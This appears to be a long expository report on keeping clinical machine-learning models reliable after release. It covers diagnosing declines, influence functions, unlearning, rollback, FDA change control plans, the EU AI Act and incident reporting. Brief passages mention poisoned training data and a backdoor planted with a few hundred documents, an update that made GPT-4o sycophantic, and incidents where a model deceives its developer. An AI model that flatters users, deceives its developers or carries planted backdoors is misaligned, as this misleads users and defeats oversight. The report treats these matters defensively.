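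| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 points | 12 points | 17 points | 17 points | 0.07–0.08 |

The random sample was about as large as a single batch, yet it gave a clearly better AUC than the latest batch. This suggests variety in the data mattered more than quantity. Using all past data made the predictions more stable but hardly changed the AUC, so a release test based on AUC alone would not have shown that benefit.

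In the averages reported by Bilionis and colleagues, retraining on the latest batch produced larger gaps between age, education and income groups than the two strategies that used older data, but the smallest gap between the sexes. These results only partly support their statement that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups.

Between consecutive versions, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. The researchers called a patient's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys. The study had 496 patients, so each of these percentages represents only a handful of people, and the differences could easily change in a larger study.

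A flip isn't necessarily an error, since the new answer may be the right one. Flips are also more likely with a weak model, and an AUC of 0.65 is weak. The study replayed old data with no doctors involved, so it measured the instability caused by retraining itself, before any feedback loop adds to it.

The researchers also tried withholding predictions for patients unlike those in the training data and referring them to a clinician. This generally improved the remaining predictions. But the model withheld more than a tenth of the weekly predictions for 8.4% of lower-income patients, compared with 5.3% of higher-income ones.

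## Tracing the cause of a decline and restoring the model

When an alarm goes off, the developer needs to know whether the update was faulty or the patients changed. A faulty update can pass every test before release, and patients can change soon after a good update.

### Two versions and two periods

Suppose a hospital's model was 90% accurate before its last update and is 82% accurate now. A developer who kept the old version can run both versions on cases from before and after the update.

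| | Old data | New data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 90% | 86% |
| New version | 87% | 82% |

The split of the 8-point fall between data and version depends on which is changed first. If the data is changed first, it accounts for 4 points (90% to 86%) and the version for the other 4 (86% to 82%). If the version is changed first, it accounts for 3 points (90% to 87%) and the data for 5 (87% to 82%).

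Both splits are correct. The update lowers accuracy by 3 points on the old patients and 4 on the new ones, so one of the 8 points arises only when both changes happen together. Each split assigns that point to whichever change it counts second. This could happen if the update did most harm to a group that has since grown. For example, suppose the old version is right for 94% of adults and 62% of children, the new version is right for 92% and 52%, and children go from one patient in eight to one in four. These numbers give exactly the four figures in the table.

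The ambiguity doesn't affect the decision to roll back, because the hospital now treats the new patients, and the old version is 4 points better for them. The other 4 points of the decline need a different remedy. The data may also not be enough to choose between the two splits. With 1,000 cases from each period and versions that disagree on 10% of them, the one-point difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

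All four figures need labels that neither version influenced, from blind review or held-out patients. The cases must also be absent from both versions' training data. This is easy to get wrong because last year's test set may have been added to this year's training set.

### What changed in the data

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of order by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. In the table above, this would attribute 4.5 points to the data and 3.5 to the update. The paper uses the method to divide a fixed model's decline among several changes in its data, such as changes in patients' ages and in how vital signs depend on age. With n possible causes, the method must evaluate 2ⁿ combinations, so ten causes require 1,024, and longer lists need approximations.

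No hospital has records in which only the patients' ages changed, so the method simulates them by giving more weight to older patients in the original data. The researchers tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained in the US Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age should matter. The method attributed about 30% of the rise in the Brier score to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data removed 37% of the decline and worked better than retraining on all the data or on the 250 Southern patients alone.

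The developer has to supply the method with a diagram of which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues show that two different causal structures can produce the same fall in performance but require different explanations, and developers generally can't tell from the data which structure is correct. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a coarser method that separates changed inputs from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. It compares the relation only for kinds of cases that occur in both periods.

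An average can also hide where the decline happened. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether a model has got much worse for any sizeable group, then look for variables that could explain the decline. They moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of patients. The test pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted differently. Correcting the extraction removed the significant decline caused by changed inputs, without retraining.

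When retraining is necessary, it can sometimes be limited to the affected group. In a second example, Singh and colleagues moved a model of health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, while updating it only for the affected group raised it to 0.75. Retraining for everyone also left one group with an AUC of 0.42, worse than random guessing, compared with 0.66 after the targeted update. The margins of error are wide, so these differences could be partly due to chance. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, the test also detected a harmful change in a small group's outcomes only 56% of the time.

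The emergency-visit problem was a fault in the data pipeline, the software that prepares the model's inputs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, explain why such faults are easy to confuse with real change. For example, a music service that predicts cancellations may record less listening because users are losing interest, or because a failed database join has replaced their listening time with zeros. The usual correction gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones, so it treats the zeros as real inactivity. In a simulated join failure, this correction produced an estimate of the model's F1 score that was off by 0.16, while assuming that nothing had changed produced one that was off by 0.09.

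Their method estimates roughly how much accuracy each repair would recover. It copies each known fault into old records with known outcomes, then weights those records to resemble the current users. Pipeline records can locate a broken component, but they don't show how much it affects the model's performance. In a 12-week demonstration with five simulated faults, for example, one failed join affected many records, yet fixing it would have gained little. Restoring out-of-date activity data in week 12 would even have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, which came from something other than the five faults.

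### Finding the feedback that did the damage

If the update caused the decline, the developer can retrain the model without one batch of feedback, such as one month's or one ward's, and check whether accuracy on the audit sample recovers. Testing 12 monthly batches one by one takes 12 training runs. If only one batch is bad, the developer can find it in at most four runs by repeatedly halving the set of batches that might contain it. It is worth repeating each run with different random starting values.

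This method can fail if several batches contain the same error. If March and April both have it, removing either batch leaves the error in the other, so accuracy doesn't recover and both appear harmless. A feedback loop makes this likely, because a model version trained on March's wrong labels helps doctors label April's patients. The developer may have to remove March's batch together with the later records that version influenced.

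Retraining without each single example would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result instead. For a training example z and a test case z′,

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (how the loss on one case changes as the parameters change), and H describes the curvature of the average training loss. Removing z should make the model worse on z′ if the value is positive and better if it is negative. The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks.

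Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the method finds the right examples. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, so they knew which sentences had taught it. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work by Ruis and colleagues on larger models, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. A developer should therefore read the flagged examples before deleting them.

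A newer method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), is much more accurate but takes more computation. It calculates the influence exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of an image model's training data, their predictions of the effect had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when they removed 20% of the data. They also removed examples at random, whereas bad feedback often comes in groups of similar examples.

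Tracing each quantity this way takes as much computation as three to five training runs. Tracing 100 wrong answers separately would take as much as 300 to 500 runs, but the average loss on an audit sample can be traced as a single quantity. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for many answers by tracing a few well-chosen combinations and estimating the rest. They tested this on a small image model and a language model with 92 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

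Poisoning may be easier to trace than ordinary errors. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that starts from as little as one affected case, finds the training examples responsible and retrains the model without them. The method removed the effects of several kinds of attack and outperformed five other detection methods.

### The records this requires

None of this works unless the developer saved the right information while the model was running.

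| Record | What the developer can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| The version, threshold and pipeline behind each output | Match a decline to a release or a software change |
| The inputs exactly as the model received them | Run old and new versions on the same cases |
| Whether and when the user saw the output | Separate independent labels from influenced ones |
| What the user changed | Distinguish a correction from an output that nobody checked |
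| Which data trained which version | Find every later version that learned from a bad batch |

Records need to include the time of each event. If an alert appeared at 10:00, the doctor ordered antibiotics at 10:15 and the nurse first opened the alert at 10:30, the alert probably didn't prompt the order. Without the opening time, it would appear that it did. The model's inputs need saving too, because staff keep adding to a patient's chart, and rerunning the model on the finished chart would give it information it lacked at the time.

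*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes mapping how the outside world, the software and the model affect one another, so that engineers can trace a change to its source. The possible sources include the system's own actions, which an ordinary list of software faults would leave out.

### Rolling back

Once the developer has a likely cause, there are several possible remedies.

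| Remedy | When it works best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roll back | The update caused the decline | Leaves bad data in the store |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is good but the probabilities are off | Can't repair the ranking |
| Delete bad data and retrain | The developer can find nearly all of it | Slow and expensive |
| Approximate unlearning | The bad data are known and the model is simple | Unreliable for neural networks |
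| Switch off | The model does more harm than good | Users lose whatever help it gave |

Rollback is usually the fastest way to restore a model. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. A rollback also requires the old threshold and inputs compatible with the old parameters, so it can fail if a laboratory has changed its units since the old version was last used.

The bad feedback stays in the database after a rollback. If the hospital retrains automatically every month, the next version will learn the same errors, so the developer should pause retraining until someone has dealt with the data.

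Users' habits may not return to normal either. Suppose nurses opened 60% of alerts before the faulty release, but only 30% after it sent them too many false alarms. After the rollback, the alerts are as good as before, but nurses may still ignore most of them. If the software counts unopened alerts as false alarms, this habit will also distort the next training set. Davis and colleagues recommend telling users about every update. They cite a surgical risk calculator that displays a banner after each one, but think bringing back a paused model may take more explanation than a banner can provide.

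### Deleting bad feedback

Researchers judge every shortcut by comparing it with deleting the bad records and retraining from scratch. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", defines unlearning as producing a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data.

That standard assumes the developer knows which records to delete. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the harder problem of repairing a model when the developer has found only some of the corrupted data. Even full retraining can then fail, because the undiscovered records are still in the training set. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods get worse rapidly when the developer has found less than 80% of the bad data. If an attacker planted 1,000 poisoned documents and the developer found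 750, the remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed to create their backdoor.

Similar records cause the same problem even without an attacker. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that deleted examples keep their influence when the training set still contains others much like them, and that even retraining from scratch removes less of this influence than people expect. Errors from a feedback loop tend to resemble each other because the same model helped produce them. Where experts can establish the right answer, correcting the labels is better than deleting the cases, because the model then trains on examples that contradict the error. Where treatment altered the outcomes, the developer faces the filtering problems described earlier.

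A developer can reduce the retraining needed to remove bad data by dividing the data in advance into, say, ten parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. Removing a bad record then requires retraining only one of the ten models. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that this approach often depends on a structure chosen before training. If 20 bad records are spread at random over the ten parts, about nine parts will contain at least one, and their models will all need retraining. Keeping all of a user's feedback in the same part would confine one attacker's ratings to that part.

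### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it. One method takes training steps in reverse, changing the parameters so that the model does worse on the data it should forget. Approximate unlearning can work well for simple models. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) came close to the results of retraining for models fitted by minimizing squared error. Their method used only the fitted model, the deleted records and a small sample of the remaining data.

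The guarantees don't apply well to neural networks. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) states that they rely heavily on impractical assumptions, such as a bowl-shaped loss. *Potion* (2024) describes a benchmark by Goel and colleagues on poisoned data, in which leading methods failed to remove the poison, and the only one with limited success severely damaged the model.

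Even perfect unlearning removes only what the model learned from the deleted records. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that knowledge the model also gained elsewhere will remain. If a chatbot picked up a false story from both user ratings and web pages, deleting the ratings may not stop it from repeating the story. A developer therefore has to test the repaired model for the original fault as well as for general accuracy.

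### Recalibrating or switching off

Recalibration is often enough when conditions have changed but the model still ranks patients well. Guan and colleagues describe a study of several clinical models in which only major shifts required full retraining.

If a disease has become more common but looks the same in those who have it, the developer can correct the model's predictions with simple arithmetic. Suppose the sepsis rate rises from 10% to 20%. The odds of sepsis rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the developer multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 2.25. A predicted risk of 30% becomes 49%. The developer needs a reliable estimate of the new rate, which missed diagnoses or successful alerts can distort.

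Davis and colleagues note that the licence for a purchased model can forbid local recalibration or retraining, which may leave a hospital to choose between tolerating the decline and switching the model off. Guan and colleagues recount that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020, after changes in its patients during the pandemic triggered spurious alerts.

The decision to switch off the model should depend on how good care would be without it. A model that has fallen from 90% to 82% accuracy may still help if staff alone would do worse, and staff who have relied on it for years may be out of practice. Switching it off would help with a later repair because new records would no longer reflect its alerts, although doctors may keep some of the habits they formed while using it.

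## Legal rules for models that change after release

A developer who retrains or recalibrates a medical model may need a regulator's permission to release the repaired version. Regulators authorise a device after reviewing tests of one version, which are little guide to how the model will behave after another year of learning from its users. This creates a dilemma that ethicists and lawyers call the update problem. Requiring a new application for every change may leave patients with a model whose performance is declining, while requiring none can let the authorised device gradually become one that nobody outside the company has checked.

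### Authorising changes in advance

The United States regulates models that change after release mainly through the predetermined change control plan. In this plan, the manufacturer of a medical device describes future changes to the device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking the FDA again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

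The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025, and the FDA's page for the 2025 version lists it as final. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, the reason for it, how often updates are likely, and whether every hospital will get the same one.
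- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance. If a version fails and the fault lies in the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes. They can improve accuracy through retraining, add a new source of the same kind of input, such as another make of scanner, or tailor the device to a group of patients it already covers. The device's intended use has to stay the same. The guidance illustrates the boundary with invented devices whose plans the FDA has already authorised:

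| Change | New application? |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining a patient monitor reduces false alarms, and sensitivity stays within the planned margin | No |
| The retrained monitor can also predict a crisis before it starts, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this | Yes |
| A skin-lesion program moves to a smartphone whose camera meets the plan's specifications | No |
| The manufacturer offers the skin-lesion program directly to patients instead of doctors | Yes |
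| The manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned, but has to define the right answers differently | Yes |

The last example matters for concept drift. If doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, a manufacturer whose plan specifies the old one will probably have to submit a new application, just when the model most needs updating. Changing the plan usually requires a new application too.

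The guidance is a recommendation, but an authorised plan is legally binding. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

### Protection against slow decline

The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The first comparison limits the total loss from bio-creep, and the second protects improvements made since the original release.

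Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the law also requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. This prevents manufacturers from using a device that has degraded without FDA review as the standard for a new one. But once the FDA clears a later application that includes the changes, the changed device can serve as the comparison, so performance could still decline slowly across several applications.

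An appendix to the guidance lists questions that a manufacturer may need to answer, including several about problems covered in earlier sections. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will prevent malicious additions to the data and keep developers from learning too much about a reused test set, and whether there is a plan for restoring an earlier version. It also asks whether the device's errors tend to occur in the same cases as errors in the reference standard, the method for establishing the right answer. This would happen if busy doctors had accepted the device's mistakes.

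None of these questions directly addresses whether the device's own output changed the outcomes in the new data. A manufacturer could follow its plan exactly and still retrain a sepsis alert on data from patients the alert had saved. A plan that required an audit sample or a holdout set would be much safer.

### Automatic updates

A plan can cover updates that software applies automatically, without a person approving each one. The FDA says it will consider such plans but regards them as more complex. It suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go and advises manufacturers to discuss these plans with the agency before submitting an application.

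Automatic updates leave less time for the checks described earlier. If a device updated every night, experts couldn't review several hundred charts before each update. The checks would have to rely on stored test cases, which quickly become less useful, or on recorded labels, which the device's own alerts may have influenced.

Little public information is available about authorised plans. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports what appears to be a recent example, GE HealthCare's MIM Contour, which helps to plan cancer treatment. Despite the headline, the software may not retrain itself, since a plan can also cover updates that engineers prepare and release by hand.

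### How often manufacturers retrain

Manufacturers rarely retrained authorised devices before change plans became available. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 AI devices through FDA records up to July 2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them at least once, but reported retraining only six, or 1.4% of the 416, on new data. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a new task, such as finding fractures in ankles as well as wrists. Wu and colleagues suggest that companies have a stronger financial incentive to advertise new features than to improve an existing model.

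The true number of retrained devices may be higher. The manufacturers of 22 devices reported a change to the model without explaining it. Even if all 22 changes involved retraining, the share of retrained devices would be below 7%. The researchers also had to limit their count to updates that went through a new FDA application, so they would have missed smaller changes that manufacturers recorded internally.

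Change plans are still uncommon. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). That share probably understates current use, because the FDA authorised the first plan only in the third quarter of 2023. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025.

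A plan only permits updates, so these counts don't show how many manufacturers have used one to retrain a model. Outsiders may find it harder to track retraining in future, because a change made under a plan needs no new application and would be missed by the method Wu and colleagues used.

### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in mentioning feedback loops by name. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any loops that remain. It also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The high-risk category includes many medical devices and most credit-scoring software, but not an ordinary chatbot or music recommender.

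The Act's specific duty on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describes these systems as adapting automatically. A company that retrains its model by hand and releases a locked version each year might therefore fall outside this duty, although its feedback loop could do just as much damage. The Act's general requirements on accuracy and training data would still apply.

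Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the developer planned and documented at the start don't count. American change plans make a similar exception.

The two systems differ in who checks the plan. In the US, the FDA reviews every plan. In the EU, the developer of a credit-scoring model normally carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the planned changes. Medical devices in the higher risk classes need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government for this work.

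Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. This duty covers gradual decline as well as sudden failure, but a developer who relies on labels that the model has influenced could still miss the decline.

These duties have been postponed by an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the main high-risk requirements, which include Article 15:

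- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Articles 43 and 72 apply only to high-risk systems, so they should have little practical effect before then. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began.

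EU medical device law mainly governs updates to a hospital model until August 2028, when the AI Act's duties will also apply. Under medical device law, a manufacturer generally needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets manufacturers combine the two sets of checks and add AI monitoring to their existing post-market surveillance.

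### Britain, Japan and international principles

The UK has endorsed change plans in principle. *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) presents five principles that the MHRA, the UK regulator, developed with its American and Canadian counterparts. The principles are guidance and do not give manufacturers a right to update a device. British law requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, and Parliament strengthened those rules with effect from June 2025.

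Japan has had a comparable scheme, IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator confirms a manufacturer's plan for improving a device, and the manufacturer then notifies the regulator of each planned change instead of applying for a new approval. This gives the regulator a record of every update. In the US, the manufacturer mostly documents planned changes in its own files, and the FDA may see a summary only with the next application.

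Regulators are trying to bring these approaches closer together. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), recommends that plans be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and managed over the product's whole life. It also recommends continued monitoring of cumulative changes. The document isn't binding, and some countries don't accept change plans, so a company could be allowed to release an update in one country while hospitals elsewhere keep the old version.

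### General-purpose models

Change plans suit a device with a measurable task. A manufacturer can promise that a monitor's sensitivity won't fall by more than two points, but an assistant that answers doctors' questions has no single performance measure to set a limit on. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for views on monitoring them after release, among other topics. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials were still working on frameworks for these products in October.

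Outside medicine, two US state laws require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Neither is likely to cover gradual degradation. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries that follow a loss of control or tampering with a model's parameters, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's law is also aimed at catastrophic harm.

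An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would probably not be reportable under either law. Even if it harmed many people, the harm would be spread over separate conversations and hard to describe as one incident.

### Should changes need permission?

The FDA recently had to defend its review of medical AI software before release. In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology AI, asked it to waive this review for certain software that detects disease or prioritises scans, if the maker already had clearance for a similar product. The company called existing procedures "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

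The FDA denied the company's request for a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI devices in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's reasons, which included varying performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency also argued that a company with one clearance may not be competent at developing its next device. The FDA suggested change plans as a way to get some of what the company wanted.

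The monitoring point is the strongest of these. Recorded labels can hide a model's errors, and an alert that prevents harm can look like a false alarm, so a regulator that waits for evidence of harm may wait a long time. Setting the tests in advance also stops a company from seeing the results and then choosing whichever measure makes its update look good.

But the petition covered much more than updates. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that it would let new products into clinics without review. That is a good reason to refuse the exemption, but a much weaker reason to review every retraining of a model the FDA has already examined.

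Delay also harms patients. Wu and colleagues found a median of 17 months between successive authorisations of a device, and the Perth simulation showed how far a model can fall behind without retraining. No company could retrain even monthly if each version needed its own application.

Change plans are a sensible compromise, but they require manufacturers to do much of the work before release. IMDRF warns that preparing a plan can raise costs and delay a device's launch. It suggests that manufacturers could instead submit the plan with their first major update, when they will also know more about how the model behaves in use. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, but couldn't identify what was keeping other companies from doing so.

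Rules for commercial manufacturers may not suit hospitals that build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

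### One model or many

Regulators also have to decide whether every hospital should run the same version. Wu and colleagues trained models to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays from one of three US hospitals, then retrained each on 5,000 images from another. The AUC rose by an average of 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one. Mixing in images from the original hospital would probably have reduced the drop, but the result is still a reason not to send an update based on one hospital's feedback to all the others.

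Letting each hospital's copy learn separately avoids that problem, but the copies will diverge until the same patient data produces different answers in different places, as Hatherley and Sparrow point out in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2022). Regulators would then have to monitor every copy. If 500 hospitals each had a version with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, there would be a 99% chance that at least one version had such a fault.

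Federated learning can keep a model identical across hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only what the model has learned, which the developer combines into a common version. Hatherley and Sparrow note that this can require expensive computing equipment, and that a common model may serve some groups of patients worse than a local one would. They don't consider separate versions a neutral choice either, because the quality of care can then depend on which hospital a patient goes to.

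### Knowing which version is in use

A doctor can't judge how far to trust an alert without knowing how the current version of the model performs. Hatherley and Sparrow accept that doctors already cope with new treatments and with equipment that differs between hospitals, but an adaptive model may change faster than doctors can adjust. They also suggest that doctors may try to steer the model towards the answers they or their patients want, which would add a new bias to the feedback.

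Frequent changes also complicate informed consent. A doctor may reasonably rely on a model because it is more accurate than the alternatives, yet be unable to explain why its advice differs from last month's. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that this makes it harder for patients to share in decisions about their treatment.

The FDA recommends that a device's labelling mention its change plan, describe the changes made so far and summarise current performance. It advises against listing changes that the manufacturer hasn't yet made, since users might think those changes were already in place. About a quarter of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined had no publicly reported arrangement for notifying users. Of the rest, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, which users may never open, and only 33% used a notice in the software itself.

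The radiology review scored the public summaries against the FDA's recommendations. They averaged 5 out of 8, and some scored zero. None described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining, so a hospital that relied on the summaries couldn't tell when its model was due to change.

An update may matter to patients even after their treatment has ended. One of the FDA's questions is whether the manufacturer will run earlier patients' data through the new version and tell them about clinically meaningful differences. A patient whose scan the old version classified as normal might want to know that the new version would have flagged it.

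## Incident reports and monitoring in the field

Much of what regulators learn about a device after its release comes from incident reports. This is passive surveillance, in which the regulator waits for reports and looks for patterns in them. It works best for sudden, visible failures, such as a monitor that doesn't sound its alarm. A model that gets slightly worse every month may never produce an event that anyone would think to report.

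### Who reports, and to whom

In the US, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. In 2026 the agency began replacing MAUDE and its other incident databases with a single system that publishes reports as they arrive. The FDA puts the running cost of the seven old databases at about $37 million a year for some 6 million reports on all kinds of products, or about $6 a report, not counting the work of writing and investigating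 them.

Each report has codes for what went wrong, which analysts can count. As of an October 2026 update, openFDA, the agency's public data service, had 250,506 reports with the code for incorrect or imprecise readings, 10,231 with the code for a computer software problem, and 13,293 with a code meaning that no suitable code was available.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts often look for a signal, meaning a problem that makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports. The proportional reporting ratio divides that share by the problem's share of a comparison product's reports. The example below compares two versions of an AI system that reads scans.

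| | Missed findings | Other problems | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New version | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Old version | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Missed findings make up 12/60, or 20%, of the reports on the new version and 10/200, or 5%, of those on the old one, a ratio of 4. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.8 to 8.8. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three reports, so an analyst who follows it would look into this one.

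Most of the ratio comes from the fall in other complaints, from 190 to 48, perhaps because the new version crashes less. Reports of missed findings rose only from 10 to 12, so the ratio doesn't mean that the new version misses four times as many findings. If hospitals used both versions equally often, the new version had only 20% more of these reports per use. If they used the old version 100,000 times and the new one a million times, the new version had 12 per million uses, compared with 100 for the old.

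Incident reports alone don't show which of two products is riskier. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (2026) compares 6,930 MAUDE reports on heart catheters, which don't use AI. Injuries made up 72% of the reports on one catheter and 29% of those on another, but the second catheter had more injury reports (457 against 289). Neither the percentage nor the count gives the risk to a patient, because the reports don't show how many procedures doctors performed with each catheter.

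The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates of harm, follow changes in those rates or compare devices. Many incidents go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and a report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm.

### Why gradual decline goes unreported

Many errors of a predictive model don't look like malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may have been reasonable, since one in five patients given an 80% chance should be healthy. If the device gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but no single patient's case would reveal this.

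Even errors that people can recognise produce few reports. If a model's miss rate rises from 10% to 14% at a hospital with 1,000 true cases a year, it misses 40 more patients a year. If staff report one miss in 100, reports rise from an average of 1 a year to 1.4.

Users also adapt to unhelpful tools by ignoring them. Babic and colleagues describe a triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it unhelpful. Nobody is likely to report it, because being unhelpful isn't normally a reportable problem. A sepsis alert that nurses have stopped opening would also produce fewer incident reports as it got worse, since an alert that nobody follows is less likely to be blamed for harm.

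The comparison between versions in the example above may not be possible. MAUDE has fields for a device's model, catalogue and lot numbers, but no separate field for its software version. An analyst could identify the version only if it appears in the description or can be worked out from another field. For an AI model that changes every month, the date of the incident could help, but that is often missing too.

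### What MAUDE contains on AI devices

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Malfunctions accounted for 91% of the reports. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither death was attributed to the device in the description. All of the reports lacked the event's location, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports for medical devices in general.

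Most of the reports concerned a few products. A system that identifies microbes had 319 and a blood glucose monitor had 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of reports, which is hard to reconcile with their table, where the four most-reported product categories account for 82%.

More reports don't necessarily mean a worse product. Some complaints about the glucose monitor came from users' own mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and its maker may report more diligently than other makers. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

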